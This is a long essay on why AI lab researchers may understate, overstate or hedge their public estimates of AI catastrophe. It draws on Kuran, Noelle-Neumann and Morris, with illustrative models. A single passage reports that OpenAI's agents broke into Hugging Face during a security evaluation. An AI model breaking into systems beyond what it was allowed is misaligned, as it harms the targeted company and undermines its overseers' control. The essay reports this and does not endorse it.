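# How reputation shapes what AI lab researchers say in public about catastrophic risk

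## Lab researchers, their statements on catastrophe and their audiences

Researchers at the companies that build the most capable AI systems now say publicly, under their own names, how likely they think AI is to cause a catastrophe. Legislators and journalists quote their figures, and other scientists treat them as expert testimony. But the researchers' colleagues, employers and friends are also listening, and they do not all want to hear the same thing. Many machine-learning researchers have laughed at talk of human extinction, while people who work on AI safety tend to expect such talk. Researchers can therefore understate or overstate their private beliefs in public.

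Suppose that a researcher privately puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10%, and that a journalist, a colleague at a machine-learning conference and a friend who works on AI safety each ask her for a number. She could say 10% to all three, or she could tell the journalist that nobody can really put a number on it, the colleague "a few percent" and the friend 20%. People do sometimes shift their answers like this. In *When people ask for your P(doom)*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, one commenter wrote that the answer "depends on who asks" and is often a "signaling answer", neither a true estimate nor odds the commenter would bet at. The commenter added that part of the aim was to have an interesting conversation. This is one person with no known tie to an AI company, so the remark shows that the behaviour exists but not how common it is in the labs.

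### Terms

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. These outcomes are very different, so a probability estimate means little unless the speaker says which of them it covers.

"Doomer" is a mostly pejorative label for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely or wants AI slowed. An accelerationist holds that companies should develop AI as fast as possible and that calls for caution do harm. People with quite different views get called doomers. Big Technology's 2025 profile *The Making Of Dario Amodei* reports that some in Silicon Valley see Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a doomer who wants to slow AI and shut out competitors, but in it he described himself as among the most bullish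 people on how fast AI will improve.

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them have concluded that AI is among the largest risks humanity faces. They overlap with professional AI safety researchers and with the rationalists, a community interested in probability and clear reasoning that gathered around LessWrong. "Safety circles" here means all of these people, together with their forums, funders and events. Some lab researchers belong to safety circles, so the friend in the example above may well be a colleague.

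### Why p(doom) figures are hard to compare

P(doom) is a person's own probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. The term goes back at least to a 2009 comment on LessWrong and spread widely in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Field (2025) noted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that published figures run from 99%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, for Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta. Much of that gap is real disagreement, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating the number, and people do not agree on what it is a probability of.

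Barnard complained in *Taboo P(doom)* that two people can give the same p(doom) while one pictures everybody dead and the other pictures humanity slowly losing control of its future with nobody killed. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, run on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of respondents did not count such disempowerment as doom. Only 21 people answered, so the percentage is unreliable, but people in safety circles evidently disagree about this too. Philosophers have not settled the matter either. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys a range of plausible definitions.

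Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, has given different estimates of catastrophic risk in answer to different questions, and the estimates are consistent. In April 2023 he published a 22% probability of an AI takeover. He also gave 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same period. On a podcast he gave a 10–20% chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead, which Al-Sibai reported under the headline *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*. An outsider who compared only the 46% with the 20% could easily conclude, wrongly, that Christiano tells the press less than he tells his peers.

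Lab researchers also can't be ranked by their numbers alone, because the numbers can cover different outcomes. Amodei's much-quoted 25% covers the destabilising of society and severe misuse of AI as well as existential threats, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. These two figures don't show which of them thinks extinction is more likely.

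Time span and conditions matter as much. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists some of the meanings people give the term: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks) or superintelligence. A person who doubts that anyone will build superintelligence soon can give a high probability of doom if it is built and a low probability overall. Estimates also depend on assumptions about human effort. Christiano put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, and at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it.

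An estimate also depends on whose judgement goes into it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gave two figures in June 2024: more than 50% as his independent impression, and 10–20% after allowing for the disagreement of other informed people. He could honestly give either figure. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that he has also called such estimates a wild guess, and Christiano has said that his own answer to a single question might be 33% one day and 66% another. Because estimates can vary this much anyway, a researcher who tells one audience 10% and another 20% has not necessarily adjusted the figure to suit them. To show that the audience made the difference, someone would have to ask the same question, with the same outcome, dates and conditions, in front of both audiences, and preferably ask it of many people.

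### Settings and audiences

The next table lists where a lab researcher can give a view. An attributed statement, which is published under the speaker's name, exposes the speaker most, but speakers can also be exposed in ways other than publication.

| Setting | Who knows who is speaking | Who can reward or punish the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Post or essay under one's own name | Everyone, for good | Employer, colleagues, accelerationists, safety circles, future employers |
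| Press interview | Everyone, and the journalist picks the quotation | All of these, plus officials and the general public |
| Signed open letter | Everyone, but among many other names | Mainly employer and colleagues; co-signers share the blame |
| Anonymous signature on a letter | The organisers, if they check identities | Nobody else, unless the list leaks |
| Off-the-record talk | The people in the room | Those same people, and anyone they tell |
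| Confidential survey | The survey team at most | Almost nobody, if the respondent trusts the promise |

Off-the-record talk deserves some suspicion, because a researcher speaking privately to a friend or teammate may value that person's opinion more than a stranger's. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus described a workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area where the icebreaker was to say one's name and one's p(doom). Giving a low number there, or refusing to give one, might take some nerve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks catastrophe very likely, has complained in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* that the number works socially like an astrological sign. If a researcher gives a higher figure in private than in public, she could be understating it in public or overstating it among friends.

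The wider public interprets a number differently from both groups. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* observes, but almost nobody would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. A researcher who foresees that reaction may soften the figure for a newspaper even if they don't fear mockery. Officials and business partners listen too. President Trump has called the labs' warnings "a hoax", and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips the labs depend on, has called them a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*.

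### Understating, overstating, hedging and silence

A researcher understates the risk when she publicly expresses less concern than she privately holds, and overstates it when she expresses more. If she privately puts the risk at 10%, she understates it by saying 2% and overstates it by saying 25% to shake a complacent friend, even if she thinks the cause is good. Neither term applies to a researcher who is sincerely wrong about the risk. Field found that the experts least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe, but an expert who says "zero" out of unfamiliarity isn't understating, because he believes it.

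Hedged wording is harder to classify. "We should take a wide range of outcomes seriously" is true whether the speaker puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 10% or 60%, so listeners learn almost nothing about the estimate even though the speaker hasn't lied. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", in a post that appears in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If he is right, press quotations will contain few false numbers but still leave readers with too mild an impression of how much risk these people see.

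Silence leaves the least evidence, and a count of public statements includes only the researchers who chose to speak. They may be the most alarmed, the most dismissive or just the ones with secure jobs.

### Other reasons to keep quiet

Fear for their reputation is only one reason researchers' public statements may differ from their private beliefs. An employer may also forbid staff to discuss its products or plans. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could, he said, speak more freely about the dangers of AI (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, New York Times). He kept the same scientific peers after he left, so his account fits a constraint of the job better than a fear of what colleagues would think. He was also famous and near the end of his career, so his case is weak evidence about junior researchers who still need a next position.

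Legal exposure can discourage or encourage public statements about catastrophic risk. An employee might reasonably worry that a plaintiff's lawyer will one day read out her post about lethal products in court. But a company that sells shares must disclose the risks to investors, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* explains. Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 includes the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This disclosure protects the company legally and is not a full account of what its researchers believe.

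Equity could also encourage staff either to understate or to overstate the risks. Staff who hold shares or options lose money if a warning damages the company. Winnerman (2026) reports in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* that Coxon gave up his stock options when he left. Yet critics accuse Amodei of exaggerating the risks to boost Anthropic's business, a charge he rejects in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. If warnings did boost business, staff with equity would gain from overstating the risks.

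Deliberate political strategy is the competing explanation hardest to distinguish from reputation, because it affects even people whose friends would applaud a high estimate. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter described a habit of stating only the lower bound of one's estimate. The low figure is easier to argue for and already justifies the action the writer wants, but it anchors readers. The commenter's examples included a 2017 summary by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, which put the risk of a severe, even existential catastrophe within a century at 1% to 10%. That same year, the commenter had guessed from private correspondence that most safety researchers at several institutes and labs were more pessimistic than that about a related claim. If this informal guess was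 right, some of the understatement came from within safety circles.

These explanations make different predictions. Employer rules should constrain a researcher in front of every outside audience and loosen when she leaves. Worry about what peers think should persist after a change of job and vary by audience within the same job. A researcher who speaks strategically will choose her wording to suit what she wants the listener to do, and will probably admit this in private. Confidential surveys alone cannot separate these causes, because confidentiality removes the fear of employers, lawyers and scornful colleagues all at once. Changes over time are also ambiguous, since a person may speak out more because the evidence has changed. Amodei, for example, told Big Technology that he had wanted to speak "more forcefully, more publicly" as AI systems grew more powerful.

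### History: from the forums to the May 2023 statement

Until the mid-2010s, AI catastrophe was a fringe topic in machine learning. People who discussed it at length mostly did so on LessWrong or at the Future of Humanity Institute, which the University of Oxford opened in its philosophy faculty in 2005. One exception was Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who answered LessWrong readers' questions about AI risk in 2011 and put the risk at roughly 5% to 50%. The institute's director, Nick Bostrom, set out the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe in a 2014 book. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* traces the idea's spread among researchers to that book and an influential forum.

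On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the lab leaders Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed, but LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with them, had not. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), no leader from Meta had signed either, and the organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact.

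The organisers thought social pressure was part of the problem. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that such concerns can be "difficult to voice" and that one aim is to create common knowledge of how many experts share them. Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, told Roose that the letter was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private, and that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a "handful of doomers". When most members of a group misjudge what the others privately think, social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance. Hendrycks, who was promoting a campaign, offered no count of private opinions.

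Two months earlier another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published a letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the largest models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, but few were from the leading labs. The employer's interest explains better than fear of ridicule why lab staff would avoid the word "pause" in March and accept the word "extinction" in May. A pause would have stopped the labs' own work, while the May sentence demanded nothing specific of anyone. Hendrycks said he had kept it short so that people who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could all sign. It contains no probability or date, so a researcher who put the risk at 1% could sign it as comfortably as one who put it at 60%. Despite the famous signatories, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility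 on the day of publication that the warning was a marketing ploy.

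## How an audience can change a stated view

Dan Hendrycks thought people in AI had kept their worries private and so misjudged how many colleagues shared them. Social scientists described this pattern in other groups decades ago, and economists have explained why even an honest adviser might hold back a true warning. Neither group was writing about AI labs, but their theories have testable implications for researchers' statements.

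### Approval against integrity

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) argued that revolutions surprise almost everybody because people hide their dislike of a government for as long as the opposition seems weak, so a hated government can look safe. In September 1977, for example, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, sixteen months before he fell. Kuran calls this hiding of views preference falsification, which he defined on the Hidden Brain episode *A Conspiracy of Silence* as "misrepresenting one's wants because of perceived social pressures".

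A p(doom) is a belief rather than a preference. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, call the misreporting of beliefs "knowledge falsification." A researcher who understates or overstates the risk falsifies her knowledge, while one who publicly welcomes a fast release schedule that she privately dreads falsifies a preference. Here, "preference falsification" refers to both.

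In Kuran's model, a person gains from being known to hold an approved position and suffers for expressing one she doesn't believe, so she states whichever position leaves her best off overall. People with stronger private views need more approval to move them, which is how Kuran explains why some of the Shah's supporters stuck with him at great danger to themselves. The model leaves out any benefit from changing the government, since one person's stated view hardly affects that. Similarly, a lab researcher who thinks AI could kill everyone probably won't prevent it by giving one interview, but the interview may well change how her colleagues treat her the following week.

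### A worked example with two audiences

Kuran's model rewards only two positions, the government's and the opposition's. A researcher who gives a probability can also move part of the way. The following model is our own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let b be her private belief, s the figure she states, nᵢ the figure that audience i approves of, and wᵢ the weight she gives that audience relative to her own honesty. She picks s to minimise

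(s − b)² + Σ wᵢ(s − nᵢ)²

The first term is the cost of departing from her belief, and the rest is the cost of disappointing each audience. Setting the derivative to zero gives

s = (b + Σ wᵢnᵢ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

so she states a weighted average of what she believes and what her listeners want to hear. All of these quantities are log-odds, meaning the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. On that scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as big a move as going from 10% to 18%, because both roughly double the odds.

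Suppose she privately puts the risk at 10%, which is −2.197 in log-odds, and a mainstream machine-learning audience approves of an estimate of 1%, which is −4.595. If she gives that audience a weight of 0.5, her stated estimate is s = (−2.197 − 2.298)/1.5 = −2.997, or about 4.8%. The table gives her stated estimates for other audiences, and the results if she averages plain percentages instead of log-odds.

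| Who is listening | She says (log-odds) | She says (plain percentages) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody she wants to please | 10% | 10% |
| Mainstream audience that approves of 1%, weight 0.5 | 4.8% | 7% |
| Safety circle that approves of 25%, weight 0.5 | 13.8% | 15% |
| Both at once | 7.4% | 11.5% |

On either scale, her answer moves towards her audience's view. But when both audiences are listening, she understates the risk on one scale and overstates it on the other. I know of no good reason to think that people reason on exactly one of these scales, so the model can't predict whether a researcher will understate or overstate the risk to both audiences at once.

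Listeners also can't infer her belief from her answer. With the same weight, calculated in log-odds, a colleague who privately believes 25% would tell the mainstream audience about 9.4%, which sounds the same as an honest 10%. If the researcher cared slightly more than twice as much about the safety circle as about the mainstream, the two pressures would cancel and she would tell a combined audience exactly 10%.

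Kuran and Sunstein describe a graduate student who might play down the danger of a toxic spill to sceptical advisers and then exaggerate it to reporters who want a story, so that neither public answer is true. They also point out that some people welcome public scorn, particularly when it earns them admiration or even a leadership role in a dissident group. The model represents this with a negative weight. If the researcher gives the mainstream audience a weight of −0.2 because its mockery raises her standing elsewhere, she says about 17%.

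### Guessing what other people think

A researcher usually has to guess what her audience approves of. In *The Spiral of Silence*, Noelle-Neumann (1974) argued that people keep watching which opinions are gaining ground because they fear isolation. Those who think their side is losing speak up less, which makes their side look even weaker, so more of them go quiet.

She tested this with surveys in West Germany. Interviewers asked people to imagine a long train journey on which the other passengers start discussing a controversial subject, and to say whether they would join in. In August 1972, among people who expected socialism to establish itself in the country, 53% of the 229 who welcomed this would have liked to discuss it, against 28% of the 388 who saw it as a danger. The larger group was therefore less willing to talk. Interest in politics didn't explain the difference, which appeared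 both among people who were interested (67% against 43%) and among the rest (34% against 16%).

This is decent evidence that people who feel they are losing talk less. But the conversation with strangers was imaginary, and people who fear socialism may differ in other ways from those who welcome it. On two of Noelle-Neumann's other topics, minorities of 17% to 25% were at least as willing to speak as the majority. She concluded that a long dispute can leave a "hard core" who no longer care about isolation. McGraw Hill's *Spiral of Silence Theory* adds that Glynn and McLeod studied a US presidential election and found little support for media bias, which plays a large part in the theory. They wondered how well the theory applies outside Germany.

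Noelle-Neumann also proposed that people's willingness to speak depends more on where they expect opinion to go than on what the majority thinks now. If so, a worried researcher who thinks concern about AI is spreading would probably speak fairly freely even while most of her colleagues disagree.

Silence can also mislead the people who keep it. AURA Lab's *Spiral of Silence* describes a workplace in which several colleagues doubt an initiative but all nod along, and each takes the others' silence for agreement. This is called pluralistic ignorance, and it can happen without any hostility. Noelle-Neumann quotes Tocqueville on religious believers in eighteenth-century France, who fell silent because they were "more frightened of isolation than of committing an error", which made the opinion of some of the French look like the opinion of the whole country.

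Under the model above, pluralistic ignorance should last longest where people avoid specifics. Suppose ten researchers all privately believe 10%, and each assumes that the other nine believe 1% and would approve of 1%. At lunch they all say 4.8%. If they take each other at their word, each now thinks the others approve of 4.8%, so at the next lunch they all say 7.8%, then 9.2%, and soon 10%. Exchanging numbers corrects their mistake even though the numbers are dishonest. If they had said nothing, or only that the risks deserve serious attention, they would have learned almost nothing about each other. Publishing a count of confidential answers should therefore help to end pluralistic ignorance, but it would do much less where colleagues really do disapprove.

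### Why many people may speak at once

Macy and Evtushenko note that scholars have used preference falsification, pluralistic ignorance and the spiral of silence to explain why the Iranian revolution and the Soviet collapse came as a surprise. These concepts don't explain what makes people break their silence. Granovetter (1978) explained this with thresholds, defining a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group she would have to see join first.

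Suppose ten worried researchers will each speak publicly only once a certain share of the group has spoken, and their thresholds are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The first speaks unprompted. That makes 10% of the group, so the second speaks, then the third, and eventually all ten have spoken. If only the second researcher's threshold were raised from 10% to 20%, the first would still speak, but nobody would follow. The two groups are almost identical in private, yet an outsider would think the first was full of alarmed people and the second had one eccentric.

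In Kuran's account, whether people support a view in public also depends on how much support they expect it to have. In one of his examples, nobody publicly supports the opposition at first. As long as people expect its support to be below 20%, any support it gains falls back to zero. If something convinces them that support exceeds 20%, everyone eventually switches to the opposition. More private discontent makes such a shift easier to start, but can't start one by itself. Private concern in a lab could therefore grow for years with little public sign of it.

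Kuran's theory fits sudden shifts almost too well. He says that revolutions look inevitable in hindsight and that few people see them coming. A wave of public warnings would be consistent with the theory, but it could also happen because researchers had just seen alarming new evidence.

Kuran and Sunstein describe another way for a wave to start, in which people's real beliefs change too. Most people judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When people repeat a warning, some listeners come to believe it because others seem to (an informational cascade), and others endorse it to win approval or avoid blame (a reputational cascade). Usually both happen together, and each endorsement makes the danger easier to bring to mind. Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an availability cascade. "Availability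 entrepreneurs", who can be activists, companies or officials, try to start one, often because they believe the claim.

Their main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State where buried chemical waste caused a national scare in the late 1970s. They say the pressure led people to endorse claims they doubted. They also describe "reputational insurance", in which an official who thinks a spill is harmless hints otherwise in case the public later decides it was dangerous. A lab researcher who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could do the same by expressing mild concern, which would slightly overstate their view.

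A cascade can also spread reassurance about a real danger. Lichtenberg (2026), writing about the public warnings of September 2026 in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many*, observes that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of a cascade is therefore poor evidence about the risk. It is also poor evidence that people had been hiding their views, because some may have formed those views during the cascade.

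### When an honest warning sounds like a biased one

The economist Stephen Morris showed in *Political Correctness* (2001) that a researcher can have a reason to lie even if she cares only about good decisions, and not about being liked or believed for its own sake. He imagines a social scientist who advises a policymaker on affirmative action. She isn't racist, but she has concluded that the policy is a bad way to fight racism. A racist adviser would also oppose it, so if she gives her honest advice, the policymaker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her other advice. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is bad to protect her influence over later decisions.

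In Morris's model the world is in one of two states, 0 or 1, with equal probability. The adviser gets an imperfect signal that is right more often than not, and then reports 0 or 1. She is either honest, and wants what the decision-maker wants, or biased, and always wants him to lean towards 1. He acts on the report, finds out the true state, revises his opinion of the adviser and then consults her again about a new problem.

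To apply this to AI, let 1 stand for "this system is dangerous". Suppose an official thinks there is an 80% chance that his adviser is honest, her signal is right 75% of the time, she reports it truthfully, and biased advisers always report danger. She reports danger and turns out to be right. By Bayes' rule, the official's confidence in her honesty becomes

(0.8 × 0.75) / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1) = 75%

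The adviser's reputation has fallen even though she was right. If she reports danger and is wrong, it falls to 50%. If she reports safety, it rises to 100% even if she is wrong, because no biased adviser in this example ever reports safety. Morris proves more generally that whenever the adviser's reports carry any information, the report that biased advisers favour lowers her reputation, whether or not it turns out to be true.

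He also proves that if later decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the decision-maker learns nothing from the first report. Honest advisers with bad news start to report safety, so reports of danger come increasingly from biased advisers. Those reports then persuade less and damage the adviser's reputation more, until even biased advisers have no reason to make them.

Several features of the model limit what it says about lab researchers:

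- The total loss of information happens only when the present decision is relatively unimportant. A researcher who expects a catastrophe within a few years also has less use for a reputation later, so she should speak sooner than one who expects it in fifty.
- The argument covers "soft" information, such as expert judgement, that the adviser can't prove she had. A p(doom) is about as soft as information gets. A test result that outsiders can reproduce is hard, and reputation gives her no reason to hide it.
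- An adviser who values telling the truth for its own sake is more likely to give an honest warning.
- Suspicion has benefits. It makes biased advisers tone down their advice, and it can help the decision-maker to learn who is biased.

The same problem arises if alarmists are a fixed type of person and aren't trying to influence anybody. In a second example of our own, suppose that 20 of 100 researchers always warn, and the other 80 warn only when they have seen something worrying. A quarter of each group has seen something worrying. There are then 40 warnings, 20 of them from people who always warn, so hearing a single warning raises the chance that the speaker is an indiscriminate alarmist from 20% to 50%.

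Sincere researchers who dislike that label will start to keep quiet. The next table shows how the value of a warning changes as they go quiet.

| Sincere researchers with real grounds who still warn | Chance that someone who warns is an indiscriminate alarmist | Chance that someone who warns has real grounds |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 8 of 20 | 71% | 46% |
| None | 100% | 25% |

In the last row, 25% of the researchers who warn have seen grounds for worry, the same share as among all researchers, so a warning is no evidence that the speaker has seen any. Silence is equally uninformative, because a quarter of the silent researchers now have grounds for worry, whereas none did at first. Each sincere researcher who stops warning also makes speaking out more damaging to the reputations of those who continue.

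Silence is much weaker evidence of indifference than a warning is of alarmism, because most people in this group are usually silent. Suppose that 20 of the 100 never warn, because they don't care, and the other 80 still warn a quarter of the time. Then 80 people are silent, and 20 of them are indifferent, so silence raises the suspicion of indifference only from 20% to 25%. The result reverses if ordinary members warn three-quarters of the time. Silence then raises the suspicion of indifference to 50%, while a warning raises the suspicion of alarmism only to 25%. This suggests that people will feel pressure to keep quiet in groups where warnings are rare and to speak up in groups where they are common.

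A lab researcher may be suspected both of alarmism and of defending the company. Morris notes briefly that if advisers could be biased in either direction, and had more than two possible reports to choose from, their reports would cluster in the middle. A researcher who wants to avoid both suspicions could similarly hedge with a moderate statement that would fit almost any estimate.

### Predictions

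Taken together, the theories make five predictions about lab researchers.

| Prediction | Why | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The same person gives different answers in different settings | People lean towards what the audience approves of | The same answer to the same question everywhere |
| Speakers hedge when very different audiences are listening | A vague answer avoids both labels | Precise figures in front of mixed audiences |
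| Researchers misjudge how worried their colleagues are | They take silence for agreement | Accurate guesses when a survey asks them |
| Many people speak soon after a few do | Each has a threshold for joining in | Prominent people speak and nobody follows |
| People shade their overall estimates more than their test results | They can't prove that a judgement was sincere | Equal reluctance to share both |

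The theories don't show that any of this happens in labs. The weights and percentages in the illustrations are made up, and with a weight of zero the first model describes a completely candid person. Employers' rules and new evidence could also produce some of these patterns. The third prediction is the most useful of the five because a gag rule might explain why researchers don't know what their colleagues think, but it wouldn't by itself explain why they all misjudge their colleagues' views in the same direction.

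People may also come to believe what they repeat. Kuran and Sunstein cite experiments in which repetition alone made a claim seem more valid, and they argue that falsified public talk can change what people privately think. Suppose the researcher who believed 10% but told her mainstream colleagues 4.8% comes to believe a figure halfway between the two in log-odds. She now believes 6.9% and, caring just as much about approval as before, says 3.7%. A confidential survey would find a smaller gap between her private and public views than before, even though her public figure is further from her original 10%.

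## Ridicule from machine-learning colleagues, accelerationists and officials

Mockery is likely to change what a lab researcher says only if she cares about the people mocking her or needs something from them. Other machine-learning researchers, accelerationists and government officials have ridiculed talk of AI catastrophe, but they have very different amounts of power over her. The table gives a rough judgement of that power, which nobody has measured.

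| | Hiring and promotion | Publication | Friendship | Policy access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning colleagues | Strong: they interview her and work beside her | Strong: they review her papers and co-write them | Strong | Weak |
| Accelerationists | Weak inside most labs, stronger if she wants to found or join a start-up | Almost none | Some, especially in San Francisco | Some, through allies in government |
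| Officials | Weak, unless she wants a government job | Almost none | Almost none | Strong, though it matters more to her company than to her |

If this is roughly right, a sneer from a teammate should matter more to her than one from the White House.

### Machine-learning colleagues

Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep-learning team, made the best-known joke. In 2015, as chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The joke rests on an argument that the problem is too distant for anyone to do useful work on it yet. But it also made the people who did work on the problem look like cranks, which might have discouraged students from choosing it as a thesis topic.

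Yann LeCun also thinks discussions of existential risk are ridiculous, according to *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, an October 2025 opinion piece in The New York Times. The piece contrasts him with his frequent collaborator Yoshua Bengio, who said he had trouble sleeping because he feared that an AI would engineer a pathogen to eliminate humanity. It describes LeCun as the head of AI research at Meta, so a worried Meta researcher who spoke up would have been contradicting one of the most senior scientists in her company.

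Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the more senior employees are generally the more concerned ones, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). If he is right, a junior researcher at Anthropic who admits to being worried is mostly agreeing with more senior colleagues. The same admission could therefore hurt a researcher's standing at one lab and help it at another.

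### Disagreement is not stigma

Many researchers dismiss the risk because they have thought about it and disagree. In August 2023 Bengio, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, explained why he had once set it aside himself. In or before 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell about the danger of losing control of AI. He followed the argument but carried on with his research as before, for reasons that he says were still common in the field:

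- Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away.
- The systems in his lab were so incompetent compared with people that he found it hard to feel threatened by them.
- Society would collect large benefits from AI long before it became dangerous.
- Future systems would probably work quite differently from current ones, so it was hard to design safety measures for them.

These are respectable reasons, but most of them depend on how far away human-level AI is. ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed Bengio's mind about that, and by the time he wrote the essay he expected it in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He had said little about catastrophe before 2023 because he wasn't very worried about it, so he hadn't been understating his concern.

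Other sceptics have objections that don't depend on dates. LeCun thinks of AI as an amplifier of human intelligence. Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that they clustered around two views of AI, as a "controllable tool" or as an "uncontrollable agent". To someone who holds the first view, asking whether a language model will take over the world makes little sense. An incident in July 2026 gave some reason to doubt the tool view. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) reports that one lab leader said the incident had substantially increased his concern that the labs would lose control.

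Researchers in the "AI ethics" camp often call artificial general intelligence a science-fiction story or a scam that draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. They support regulation, so their scorn doesn't come from wanting AI to go faster.

Scientists also differ in how much weight they give to speculative estimates. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that machine-learning researchers sound far too relaxed in public, given that half of them think their work has at least a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. A commenter objected that this treats cautious scientists as if they had accepted the estimate and failed to act on it. The commenter argued that these scientists have stricter standards of evidence, and that "the hard-nosed lab scientist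 with little patience for philosophy" has some of the strictest.

Bengio gives a historical example of the same habit. In 1939 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard were discussing whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Szilard later recalled that Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought it conservative to play down the possibility, whereas Szilard thought it conservative to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. A lab researcher who privately says 10% and publicly says "it's very speculative" may just have picked up Fermi's professional habit, without any fear of ridicule.

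Stigma attaches to the person who raises the worry. For example, one speaker in *Why They Disagree*, a December 2025 study of the arguments people make about AI risk, attributed the whole discussion of existential risk to male status anxiety. The study also records six speakers who accused researchers and institutions of self-censorship, denial or motivated thinking. A listener who accepts either accusation no longer has to consider whether the other side is right.

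Ridicule may also have affected researchers' beliefs long before anyone asked for their opinions. Only 21% of the experts in Field's survey had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. If jokes about Mars taught researchers that the safety literature wasn't worth reading, many of them would be sincerely unworried, and even a perfectly confidential survey would find no gap between their public and private views. But specialists ignore most of the literature outside their own field anyway, so ridicule may not explain the 21% figure.

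### What Hinton and Bengio changed

People who dismissed warnings about AI could once point out that the person giving them wasn't an expert. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites two news stories about Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, that show how this changed. According to the headline of the earlier story, Schmidt advised people to ignore Elon Musk's fears about AI because Musk was "no computer scientist". In May 2023 Schmidt said that AI posed an existential risk and could harm or kill many people.

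By then Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio were giving the warnings, and both were undeniably computer scientists. Hinton has since won a Nobel Prize, and Bengio is the most-cited living researcher in any discipline, according to the *New York Times* piece. Hinton told Obsolete that the biggest change of the last few years was that people who are "hard to dismiss" now say AI is dangerous, and gave Schmidt as an example. A junior researcher who raises the subject today can cite the people who invented much of her field.

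Field's survey suggests that the subject had become fairly respectable by early 2025. Of the experts surveyed, 78% agreed or strongly agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The sample was small, though, and experts could agree with that statement without committing to any probability of catastrophe. Field also noted that online debate about the risk had started to turn tribal.

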